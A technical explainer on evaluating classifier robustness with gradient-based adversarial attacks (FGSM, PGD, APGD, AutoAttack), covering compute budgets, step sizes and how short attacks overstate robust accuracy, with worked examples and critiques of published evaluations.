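# Choosing adversarial attacks under small iteration budgets: PGD variants and alternatives

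## What a gradient attack computes and what robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The standard case is an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly but may mislabel it once every pixel has shifted by a few brightness levels. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for such changes. Researchers attack their own models and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives one reason to search instead of sampling at random: if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

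Most attacks search for errors by following gradients, and each gradient takes computation. An evaluator limited to ten gradients per image will generally find fewer errors than one who can compute a thousand. The size of the difference depends on the model and on how the attack uses its gradients.

### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, its pixel values) and computes a score, or logit, for each class, $z_1, \ldots, z_K$. It predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to 1, and it grows as $p_y$ falls.

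Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

A gradient attack assumes white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, because backpropagation needs the weights. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with a principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to one who knows less.

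### The allowed changes

A threat model sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here the attacker wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack), though some attacks aim at one chosen wrong class. The attacker's capability is defined by a limit on the size of the change $\delta$, which most papers measure with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The attacker may use any $\delta$ whose norm is at most ε, as long as the result is still a valid image.

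On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, so an attack can change a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale to anything from 92 to 108. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are not interchangeable, because shifting all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the common ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for this dataset.

Many papers call ε a "budget", but the word can also refer to computation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses it for both a perturbation budget and a query budget, which counts runs through the model. From here on, *radius* means ε, the size of the change, and *budget* means computation.

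Carlini and colleagues call norm limits of this kind a "highly limited" description of real attackers, who have no reason to obey them. They still use these limits because the limits make robustness well defined, and because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

### One step and several steps

The cheapest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for the ℓ∞ case:

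$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

The attack computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack in this form:

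$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" survives because climbing $L$ is the same as descending $-L$.) The starting point $x^0$ is either the original image or a random point within the radius.

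In each iteration, a forward pass runs the current altered image through the network to compute the scores and the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient at that image, which generally differs from the gradient at the original. The attack moves each pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, then projects the result. For the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips each pixel to within the radius of its original value. Suppose the radius is 8, the step is 2, and the random start moved a pixel from 100 to 107. If the pixel's gradient entry is positive, the step moves it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. If the next gradient entry is negative, the pixel moves to 106.

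For the ℓ2 norm, the attack rescales the gradient to length $\alpha$ at each step instead of taking its signs. If the accumulated change grows longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε. Choosing $\alpha$ when iterations are few is a separate problem.

### A linear example

A model with two classes and four input features shows what one step can do. Let $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the correct class's score minus the other's, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5, -3)$ and $b = 0.2$. The model is right whenever $s(x)$ is positive. At $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3)$, $s(x)$ is $1.2 - 0.4 + 0.4 - 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5$.

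An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.1. Changing input $i$ this way reduces the lead by $0.1 \times |w_i|$, so the total reduction is $0.1 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 3) = 0.65$. The new input is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4)$, the lead is $-0.15$, and the model misclassifies it. No other change within the radius reduces the lead more, because each input's contribution is already at its maximum. In general, the worst ℓ∞ change of radius ε moves a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

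FGSM finds this change in one step. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, and its gradient at $x$ is $-0.378\,w$, or roughly $(-0.76, 0.38, -0.19, 1.13)$. The signs are $(-, +, -, +)$, which match the moves just described. PGD, starting from the original input with a step size of 0.025, lowers the lead to 0.34, 0.18, 0.01 and finally −0.15. It reaches the same point as FGSM after four iterations, computing four gradients with identical signs.

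The choice of norm matters even in this small example. An ℓ2 attacker with radius 0.1 can shift the score by at most 0.1 times the Euclidean length of $w$, which is 0.38, so it cannot change the model's prediction.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why imperceptible changes work. With $n$ inputs and a mean absolute weight $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each one stays tiny. With 3,072 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a radius of 8/255, the shift is 0.96. Random noise of the same size shifts the score by zero on average, because its contributions cancel. They also tested logistic regression, a linear two-class model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST digit dataset. FGSM with a radius of 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.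 For this model, the FGSM change is provably the worst one within the radius.

### Why further steps help

The four-step run gained nothing because the gradient's signs never changed. If every entry of the gradient keeps its sign throughout the allowed box, the loss is monotonic along each coordinate, so the corner that FGSM jumps to is the maximum. Further steps help only when the loss surface bends enough within the radius to flip some of those signs.

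Neural networks bend in this way because most contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and many contain max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. A change to the input switches some of these units, and the gradient computed before the switch is then no longer accurate. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that FGSM at radius 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units in a small CIFAR-10 network. The loss also bends when the scores are purely linear and there are three or more classes, because the cross-entropy gradient is a mixture of the classes' weight vectors that shifts as the probabilities change. A single step may then point between two rival classes and reach neither.

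FGSM and PGD can give very different measured accuracies. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked an ordinarily trained 28-layer network that classified 91.65% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. At radius 4/255, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 21.90%, and PGD with repeated random starts reduced it to 0.02%. PGD may need only a few steps, however. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended network on ImageNet photographs and needed a median of three iterations per image. At small radii the loss surface may curve very little, and Mądry and colleagues observed that FGSM then finds adversarial examples close to those PGD finds.

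### Adversarial training

Models with some real resistance to attack mostly get it from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each batch of training images with the current model and then updates the weights on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem, in which the attack searches for the change that maximizes the loss and training searches for the weights that minimize this maximum. The attack runs afresh at every update, so a longer attack means more computation throughout training. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven iterations, with step 2 and radius 8. Together with the weight update itself, these make each update take about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. In their runs, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of iterations, which gave them some reason to think a short attack was adequate.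 A single step is riskier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut a digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM at larger radii resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

The goal is to measure worst-case accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under *every* change within the radius. Computing it exactly is rarely possible. As *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) notes, it means solving an NP-hard problem, one for which nobody knows an efficient general method, for each test input. Accuracy under an attack instead counts the inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the attack tried. PGD-10, PGD run for ten iterations, tries about ten points in a 3,072-dimensional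 box.

Measured robust accuracy can be higher than worst-case accuracy but never lower, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A successful attack produces an altered input that the model demonstrably gets wrong. A failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists, because it may have missed one, so a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is.

A few networks are small enough to check this against the truth. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes an exact solver that settled every MNIST test image for four small convolutional networks, and sets the result beside that of PGD. Restated as accuracies:

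| ℓ∞ radius | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact worst-case accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD was far more likely to miss an image when the smallest change that causes an error was close to the radius. The attack then has very little room to find the error.

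Part of the shortfall arises because the attack maximises cross-entropy, which is only a surrogate for misclassification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that maximising a surrogate of this type does not guarantee any increase in errors. For example, a model that gives the correct class probability 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each is right, with a loss of 0.92. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and a single other class 0.55, it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so an attack that selects the point with the higher loss would choose the one the model classifies correctly.

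For larger networks, the true robust accuracy remains unknown, and stronger attacks only lower the upper bound on it. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later measured 44.04% on the publicly released model using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds. Occasionally a proof also gives a lower bound. For one MNIST model, the original evaluation gave 96.38%, AutoAttack gave 93.96%, and a verification method guaranteed at least 93.32%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, and the original evaluation overestimated it by at least 2.4 points.

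The iteration limit in a short attack normally reflects the evaluator's computing resources. Carlini and colleagues argue that the result should not be read as accuracy against an attacker with little computing power, because hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000. Small budgets are still common. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) calls PGD-10 a standard choice for comparing robustness on training and test data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports cutting AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 for lack of computing resources. Its evaluation also left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, on the ground that it was much less effective and posed no threat to the models tested. The resulting accuracies were about half a point above the public leaderboard's.

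Overstating robust accuracy by half a point does little harm if the error is about the same for every model in a comparison, but a weak attack may overstate one model's accuracy far more than another's. Scionis and colleagues observe that a high score from a weak attack looks the same as one from a strong defence. Lee and Chandrakasan demonstrated the problem with two versions of the same CIFAR-10 network, one of them trained with an excessive penalty on large weights. Under PGD with five iterations and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the penalised network kept 7.11% accuracy and the plain one 0.12%. With 100 iterations, the penalised network lost this apparent advantage and fell below 0.1%.

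## What a compute budget counts

PGD-5 and PGD-100 are easy to compare because every PGD iteration takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Other attacks do more or less work per iteration, so "100 iterations" can mean different amounts of computation. An evaluator can count iterations, passes, arithmetic operations or seconds, and the choice can change which of two attacks appears to use less compute.

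### Iterations and passes

AutoAttack contains three kinds of attack, which need different numbers of passes through the model per iteration. APGD, the PGD variant that sets its own step size, needs one forward and one backward pass. Square Attack tries random changes without computing gradients, so each try (a query) needs one forward pass. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, needs three passes. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) counts a forward and a backward pass for the gradient step, then another forward pass to check whether the new point is misclassified. Each FAB run ends with three more forward passes that refine the best point found. A limit of 100 iterations would therefore mean 100 passes for Square Attack, 200 for APGD and 303 for FAB.

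The three-pass figure holds only when FAB aims at one chosen wrong class. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score. Computing these one class at a time takes ten backward passes per iteration on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein found that this took too much computation on datasets with many classes and put the targeted version into AutoAttack. A cap on iterations would allow the untargeted version more passes than the targeted one. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) caps passes instead, for this reason and because some attacks also run restarts or tune their own settings.

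### Operations and seconds

Passes are a better unit, but counting them treats a forward and a backward pass as equal, which is roughly right for an attack. In a layer that multiplies its input by an $m \times n$ weight matrix, the forward pass needs $mn$ multiplications, and sending the gradient back to the layer's input needs another $mn$. Training also computes the gradient for the weights, which takes $mn$ more, but an attack doesn't need it. If attack code computes the weight gradients anyway, a PGD iteration takes about three forward passes' worth of arithmetic instead of two. Square's arithmetic stays the same, so counting operations would then favour Square more than counting passes does.

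*Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, reports both the passes and the running time of AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against four defended models, all run on the same type of GPU. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Square's forward passes ran about 10% faster than targeted APGD's mix of forward and backward passes on two of the models, and 36% faster on a third.

The time each pass takes depends heavily on the model's size. AutoAttack used an average of 5,792 passes per image and took 548 seconds against a PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Against an XCiT-L12, a large vision transformer, it used 5,755 passes and took 6,046 seconds, eleven times as long. A limit on passes is therefore a reasonable way to compare attacks on one model, but it doesn't hold computation constant across models.

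Passes and seconds can also rank two attacks differently on the same model. On the study's fourth model, whose defence obfuscates its gradients, FAB used 638 passes per image and took 166 seconds, while Square used 551 passes and took 313 seconds. Square used fewer passes but took longer than FAB in all four configurations that Melis and colleagues ran on this model. They don't explain why, but batching may be part of the reason. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many images at once, and Square's batches shrank as it broke images and removed them, whereas FAB broke none.

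Batching can also make two attacks with identical pass counts differ in running time. PGD-100 and five runs of PGD-20 both use 200 passes per image. The five runs are independent, so a GPU with spare capacity can process them in parallel and finish after 20 sequential steps, while PGD-100 needs 100. If the GPU is already full, the difference largely disappears.

Some work happens outside the network and adds seconds without adding passes. Each FAB iteration solves a small geometric problem that takes about as much computation as sorting all the input values. Croce and Hein expected this to be negligible except for shallow models, and the timings are consistent with that. On a 28-layer network, FAB ran about 2,640 passes a second and targeted APGD about 2,580.

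### A cost ledger

The table gives the compute used on one surviving input, meaning one on which every attack fails and therefore runs to the end. "Five restarts" means five runs in all. The counts leave out the single forward pass that checks the final point of a PGD run.

| Attack | Iterations or queries | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
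| PGD-10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| PGD-20, five restarts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AutoAttack: APGD on cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AutoAttack: targeted APGD, 9 classes | 900 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| AutoAttack: targeted FAB, 9 classes | 900 | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| AutoAttack: Square | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack, all four | 6,900 | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

AutoAttack uses about 490 times as many passes as PGD-10 on such an input. Square accounts for 72% of AutoAttack's iterations and 51% of its passes. Square took 42% to 49% of the running time in the ℓ∞ timings of Melis and colleagues.

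Their pass counts can also be used to check the table. AutoAttack runs its attacks in the order shown, each one only on the images that survived the earlier attacks. On the 28-layer network, 67.8% of the images reached FAB, which added 1,850 passes per image when averaged over all 1,000 images. That is 2,729 passes for each image FAB attacked, compared with 2,727 in the table. The same calculation for Square gives 5,004, compared with 5,000 in the table.

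Because images drop out once an attack succeeds on them, a robust model takes more passes to evaluate than a weak one. The average was 6,683 passes per image on the 28-layer network and 1,818 on the model with obfuscated gradients, where only 13.5% of images remained at the end.

The standard version seems to have changed little since 2020. In 2025, Melis and colleagues describe the same four attacks in the same order. They write that targeted APGD aims at the ten highest-scoring wrong classes, but CIFAR-10 has only nine. RepositoryStats' *fra31 / auto-attack*, a page of statistics on the official code, showed that the last change was two years old when the repository was five years old. A copy of the project's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists one relevant change, the addition in September 2021 of automatic checks for models on which the standard version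 may be unsuitable.

Often, most of these passes do not lower the measured accuracy. On the 28-layer network, the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 67.8%, and FAB and Square then used 78% of all the passes without lowering it further. On the model with obfuscated gradients, however, Square cut accuracy from 24.4% to 13.5%. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust models and keeping the full set for cases where the evaluator suspects obfuscated gradients. This saves passes, but an evaluator who fails to recognize obfuscated gradients could overestimate the model's robustness.

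Using more than AutoAttack's 9,727 passes on a single kind of attack may also gain very little. One team evaluated its own defence with a PGD variant that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 72,000 passes per surviving image at two passes per iteration, and measured 52.81% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein got 52.84% for the same defence with AutoAttack.

### Randomised defences

Some defences randomise part of the model, so the same image can get different scores and gradients on different runs. A single gradient is then a noisy estimate of the average gradient. The usual remedy, Expectation over Transformation, is to compute the gradient several times at the same point and step along the average. Averaging $k$ independent gradients reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ but takes $k$ times as many gradient computations per step.

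Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5. One 100-iteration run of APGD therefore takes 4,000 passes instead of 200, and they made two such runs with different losses. They also modified Square to evaluate each proposed change by its average effect over 20 forward passes. To limit the compute, they cut its iterations from 5,000 to 1,000, which still takes 20,000 passes. They left out FAB because it returns points so close to the model's decision boundary that slight randomness can undo the misclassification. The total is 28,000 passes per surviving image, nearly three times as many as in the standard version.

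Averaging gradients severely limits the number of steps an attack can take on a small budget. With 200 passes per image, an evaluator can take 100 steps using single gradients, or five steps that each average 20 gradients. It therefore helps to check first how much the randomness matters. Croce and Hein judged that it had little influence on one family of three models. They attacked one of the models without averaging and reused the resulting images on the other two. Robust accuracy on one of those two was 9.92%, compared with the roughly 47.6% implied by the defence's own evaluation.

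Melis and colleagues report that averaging brought only marginal benefits, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. On the 28-layer network, averaging increased the number of passes APGD used per image from 196 to 197. Averaging twenty gradients per step would have increased it to nearly 4,000, so they cannot have tested averaging on that scale.

### Fewer images or fewer steps

For another randomised defence, Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 images instead of 10,000 because the full test set required too much computation. Keeping all the images and shortening the attack could have reduced the computation just as much, but it would have produced a different kind of error.

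Using fewer images produces sampling error. If the attack would leave a share $p$ of all images correctly classified, the standard error of the figure measured on $n$ random images is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error from sampling test images is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images, 1.0 with 2,500 and 0.5 with 10,000. Sampling error can raise or lower the measured accuracy, and readers can estimate its likely size from the published accuracy and the number of images.

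An attack with too few steps can only overstate robust accuracy, and testing on more images doesn't reduce this bias. If PGD-25 overstates accuracy by three points, running it on 10,000 images gives a 95% confidence interval of about one point either side of the overstated value. A reader can't calculate the size of the bias from the published result.

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 500,000 passes and expects an accuracy near 50%. That is enough to run PGD-25 on 10,000 images, with a standard error (SE) of 0.5 points, or PGD-100 on 2,500 images, with an SE of 1.0 points. The typical total error is $\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{SE}^2}$. If PGD-100 has no bias, running it on fewer images gives a more accurate figure only if PGD-25's bias exceeds 0.87 points.

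Croce and Hein ran an almost exact test of this trade, on the same defence with obfuscated gradients that Melis and colleagues later used. With 5,000 queries on each of 10,000 test images, Square left 20.44% robust accuracy. With ten restarts of 10,000 queries on each of only 500 images, it left 8.0%. Both versions allow at most 50 million queries in total. The standard error on 500 images at that accuracy is 1.2 points, far too small to account for a drop of more than 12 points.

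### A reduced evaluation from June 2026

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* proposes a replacement for a classifier's final layer, adds it to existing robust models, and tests the modified models against the originals. Its evaluation shortened AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and left out the FAB attack. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it also used only a fixed random quarter of each test set, or 2,500 images.

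These cuts saved very different amounts of compute. The quarter sample removed 75% of it. Assuming nine target classes and 5,000 Square queries, as in the standard version, dropping FAB removed 2,727 of the 9,727 passes on each surviving image. Going from 100 steps to 40 removed only 1,200, or 12%, because most of AutoAttack's passes come from its other components.

The paper justifies the shorter attack on the grounds that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early, while extra steps on robust images rarely succeed. It attributes the half-point gap between its results and those on RobustBench, the public leaderboard, to borderline images that the shorter attack misses. According to the paper, the gap doesn't affect comparisons because it used the same settings for every model.

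The half-point gap is weak evidence about the missing steps, because sampling alone could produce it. RobustBench's CIFAR figures come from all 10,000 test images, and accuracy on a random quarter of them will differ from the full-set figure by chance. The standard error of that difference is 0.87 points at 50% accuracy (the formula above, multiplied by $\sqrt{0.75}$ because the sample is a quarter of the full set). It is still about 0.8 points, more than the gap itself, at the accuracies the paper reports for the original CIFAR-10 models, 58.0% to 74.1%. Finding a similar gap for several models doesn't rule out chance, since all of them were tested on the same 2,500 images and an easy sample raises every score. The true bias could be close to zero, or it could be well over half a point and partly hidden by a hard sample.

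The claim about comparisons requires the stronger assumption that the shortened attack misses the same share of images on every model. This may be nearly true among the original models, which got their robustness mainly from adversarial training. It is less certain between one of those models and its modified version. The paper warns that the new layer obfuscates gradients and makes the model's output jump as the input changes, so it attacks smoother substitutes for the modified model and also runs Square on the model itself. But the leaderboard has no 100-step figures for the modified models, so the half-point estimate does not cover them. The smallest improvement the paper reports, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is ten images out of 2,500, and a modest difference in bias could produce it.

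For other kinds of models, the justification would have to assume that few images first fail after step 40, and previous results show that this varies. For instance, Lee and Chandrakasan's over-penalised network appeared robust under a short attack but not under a long one. Leaving out FAB also requires an assumption. On one CIFAR-10 defence tested by Croce and Hein, accuracy was 33.61% under targeted APGD, 31.19% under FAB and 29.35% under all four attacks together, so no single attack had found all the failures.

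A log of a 100-step APGD run doesn't establish how a 40-step run would perform, even if most failures happen before step 40. APGD's step-size schedule depends on the total number of iterations. It can first reduce the step size after iteration 22 in a 100-step run but after iteration 9 in a 40-step run, so the two runs can diverge after iteration 9.

A direct test would run the 100-step APGD attacks on the images that survived the 40-step version and count how many more the model misclassifies. Because both attacks use the same images, sampling error largely cancels. If the extra steps caused the model to misclassify another 0.5% of the 2,500 images, the standard error of that figure would be 0.14 percentage points. The test would take up to 2,000 passes per surviving image, about a third of the number the reduced evaluation had already used on it. It would work equally well on the modified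 models, which the leaderboard doesn't cover.

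## Step size and step direction

### How far a run can move

An $\ell_\infty$ attack that takes $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ can move each pixel by at most $\alpha T$. If $\alpha T < \epsilon$, a run that starts from the original image cannot reach the edge of the allowed range, however good its gradients are. A random start can place a pixel at one end of the range when the gradient points to the other end, $2\epsilon$ away, so a run needs $\alpha T \geq 2\epsilon$ to be able to reach either end from any starting point.

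The table shows this calculation for the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. The last two columns give PGD's score shift as a share of the largest possible shift, assuming a linear model, where the gradient's signs never change.

| Step | Iterations | Reach | Shift from the original image | Average shift from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 5 | 5/255 | 63% | 53% |
| 1/255 | 10 | 10/255 | 100% | 86% |
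| 2/255 | 5 | 10/255 | 100% | 86% |
| 2/255 | 10 | 20/255 | 100% | 100% |

Five steps of 1/255 from the original image can change each pixel by at most 5/255, so the attack's effective radius is 5/255 even if the paper reports 8/255. FGSM would make the full 8/255 change with a single gradient.

On a real network, some signs change between iterations, and steps in opposite directions cancel. A pixel that moves up on seven of ten iterations and down on three ends four steps from where it began, which is 4/255 with the smaller step and 8/255 with the larger. A reach of exactly ε therefore leaves no room for changes of direction. The training attack of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of 2 with a radius of 8, has a reach of 14. That is enough to move a pixel from the centre of the range to either end with 6 to spare, but not to cross the whole range, which is 16 wide.

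The same limit applies in ℓ2, where $T$ steps of length $\alpha$ cannot add up to a change longer than $\alpha T$.

### A ten-step attack weaker than FGSM

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, July 2026) shows how too little reach can affect a published result. Rajhans and Khawarev wanted to know why ten-step PGD had done less damage than FGSM in their earlier work. Their model was a small neural network that detects phishing web addresses or network intrusions from a table of features, such as URL length. They rescaled every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacked the network at nine evenly spaced radii up to 0.30. They report a robustness index, the average accuracy over radii from 0 to 0.30, so a lower index means a stronger attack.

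On the intrusion data, FGSM lowered the index to 0.713. PGD with its default step of 0.01 lowered it only to 0.761, although it computed ten times as many gradients. Rajhans and Khawarev then varied the step size and kept the ten iterations. The two middle columns below are derived from their settings, for a run that starts at the original input.

| Attack | Reach | Radii within reach (of 9) | Robustness index |
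|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | full radius | 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD-10, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.776 |
| PGD-10, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.761 |
| PGD-10, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.724 |
| PGD-10, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD-10, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.674 |

Reach accounts for the order of the results. With a step of 0.02, PGD still can't get to the edge at the three largest radii, and it is slightly weaker than FGSM. With a step of 0.05 it can get there at every radius, and it is stronger. Rajhans and Khawarev report the same crossover on the phishing data. With the smallest step, PGD seems to have done almost nothing, since the index of 0.776 is about the same as the 0.774 accuracy they report for this model without any attack. (An attack should not raise accuracy, so the two figures probably come from different samples of records.)

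Their explanation of the effect contains several errors. They describe 0.01 as the largest radius divided by the number of steps, but 0.30 divided by ten is 0.03. They call 0.01 the weakest setting they tested, although 0.005 was weaker. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, which is enough to reach the edge at the three smallest radii but only a third of the way to it at 0.30. They argue instead that clipping keeps PGD away from the edge at small radii and that the ten steps use up the full radius at 0.30. Starting from the original input, the attack would produce the same points at radius 0.30 as at 0.10, because it would not need clipping at either radius.

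Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the problem is specific to rescaled tabular data. However, five steps of 1/255 would fail on images in the same way, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the type of data. They recommend a step of ε divided by the number of steps, set separately for each radius. The steps then add up to exactly ε, which leaves no room for changes of direction. Their strongest results came from steps that add up to 1.7 and 3.3 times the largest radius.

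### Fixed steps

Most fixed-step attacks set the step size by one of two simple rules. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) gives ε/4 as a typical choice in early work on CIFAR-10. Another common rule is about $2.5\varepsilon/T$, which lets the attack move a total of 2.5ε for any number of iterations $T$, 0.5ε more than it needs to cross the whole allowed range.

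A fixed step of ε/4 and a step of 2.5ε divided by the number of iterations are equal at ten iterations, where both are 2/255 for a radius ε of 8/255. At five iterations, the fixed steps can cover a total distance of only 1.25ε, while the second rule doubles the step to ε/2. At 100 iterations, the second rule shrinks the step to ε/40, or 0.2/255.

Large steps ensure that an attack can reach the edge of the allowed range in few iterations, but they make the search coarse. An attack that starts from the original image with a step of 2/255 can only leave a pixel at a multiple of 2/255 away from its original value (or at the edge of the valid pixel range). If the loss is highest somewhere in between, the pixel jumps back and forth across that point. In the extreme case, a step of 2ε sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range, wherever the pixel was before, so the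 attack tries only corners of the allowed box.

Croce and Hein compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models trained or designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks, using 100 iterations and five restarts. The table shows the robust accuracy of four of the CIFAR-10 models under PGD without momentum and under APGD. All the attacks maximised cross-entropy.

| Model | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD |
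|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper variant | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity (radius 0.02) | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 3.53% |
| Feature-scattering defence | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

No fixed step was best for all four. Choosing 2ε instead of ε/4 would have overstated robust accuracy by 11 points on the diverse ensemble, while the opposite choice would have overstated it by more than nine points on the feature-scattering model. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like the feature-scattering model reshape the loss surface so that following the gradient closely stops working. PGD with a step of 2ε then does better because it acts as an informed random search, jumping from corner to corner.

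Reach hardly mattered in these runs, because even a step of ε/10 could cover 10ε in 100 iterations. On Mądry and colleagues' network, ε/10 did only 0.1 points worse than ε/4. In ten iterations, ε/10 would reach exactly ε, so the small gap at 100 iterations is weak evidence about which of the two steps to use at ten.

### How APGD chooses its step

APGD starts with large steps, to explore the allowed set, and shortens them when progress slows. The user sets only the number of iterations, $N$. In the ℓ∞ version, each iteration makes two calculations:

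$$z = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha_k \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k))\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point $z$. The second moves three quarters of the way to $z$ and adds a momentum term equal to a quarter of the previous iteration's movement. The first iteration has no previous movement, so it goes all the way to $z$.

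APGD's initial step is 2ε. Suppose the radius ε is 8 and a pixel starts at its original value, an offset of 0. If its gradient is positive, the first step moves it to an offset of 8. If the gradient then turns negative, $z$ is at −8. Plain PGD with this step would move the pixel to $z$, but APGD moves it by $0.75 \times (-16) + 0.25 \times 8 = -10$, to an offset of −2. Momentum therefore lets APGD reach points inside the box even while its nominal step is large enough to jump between corners.

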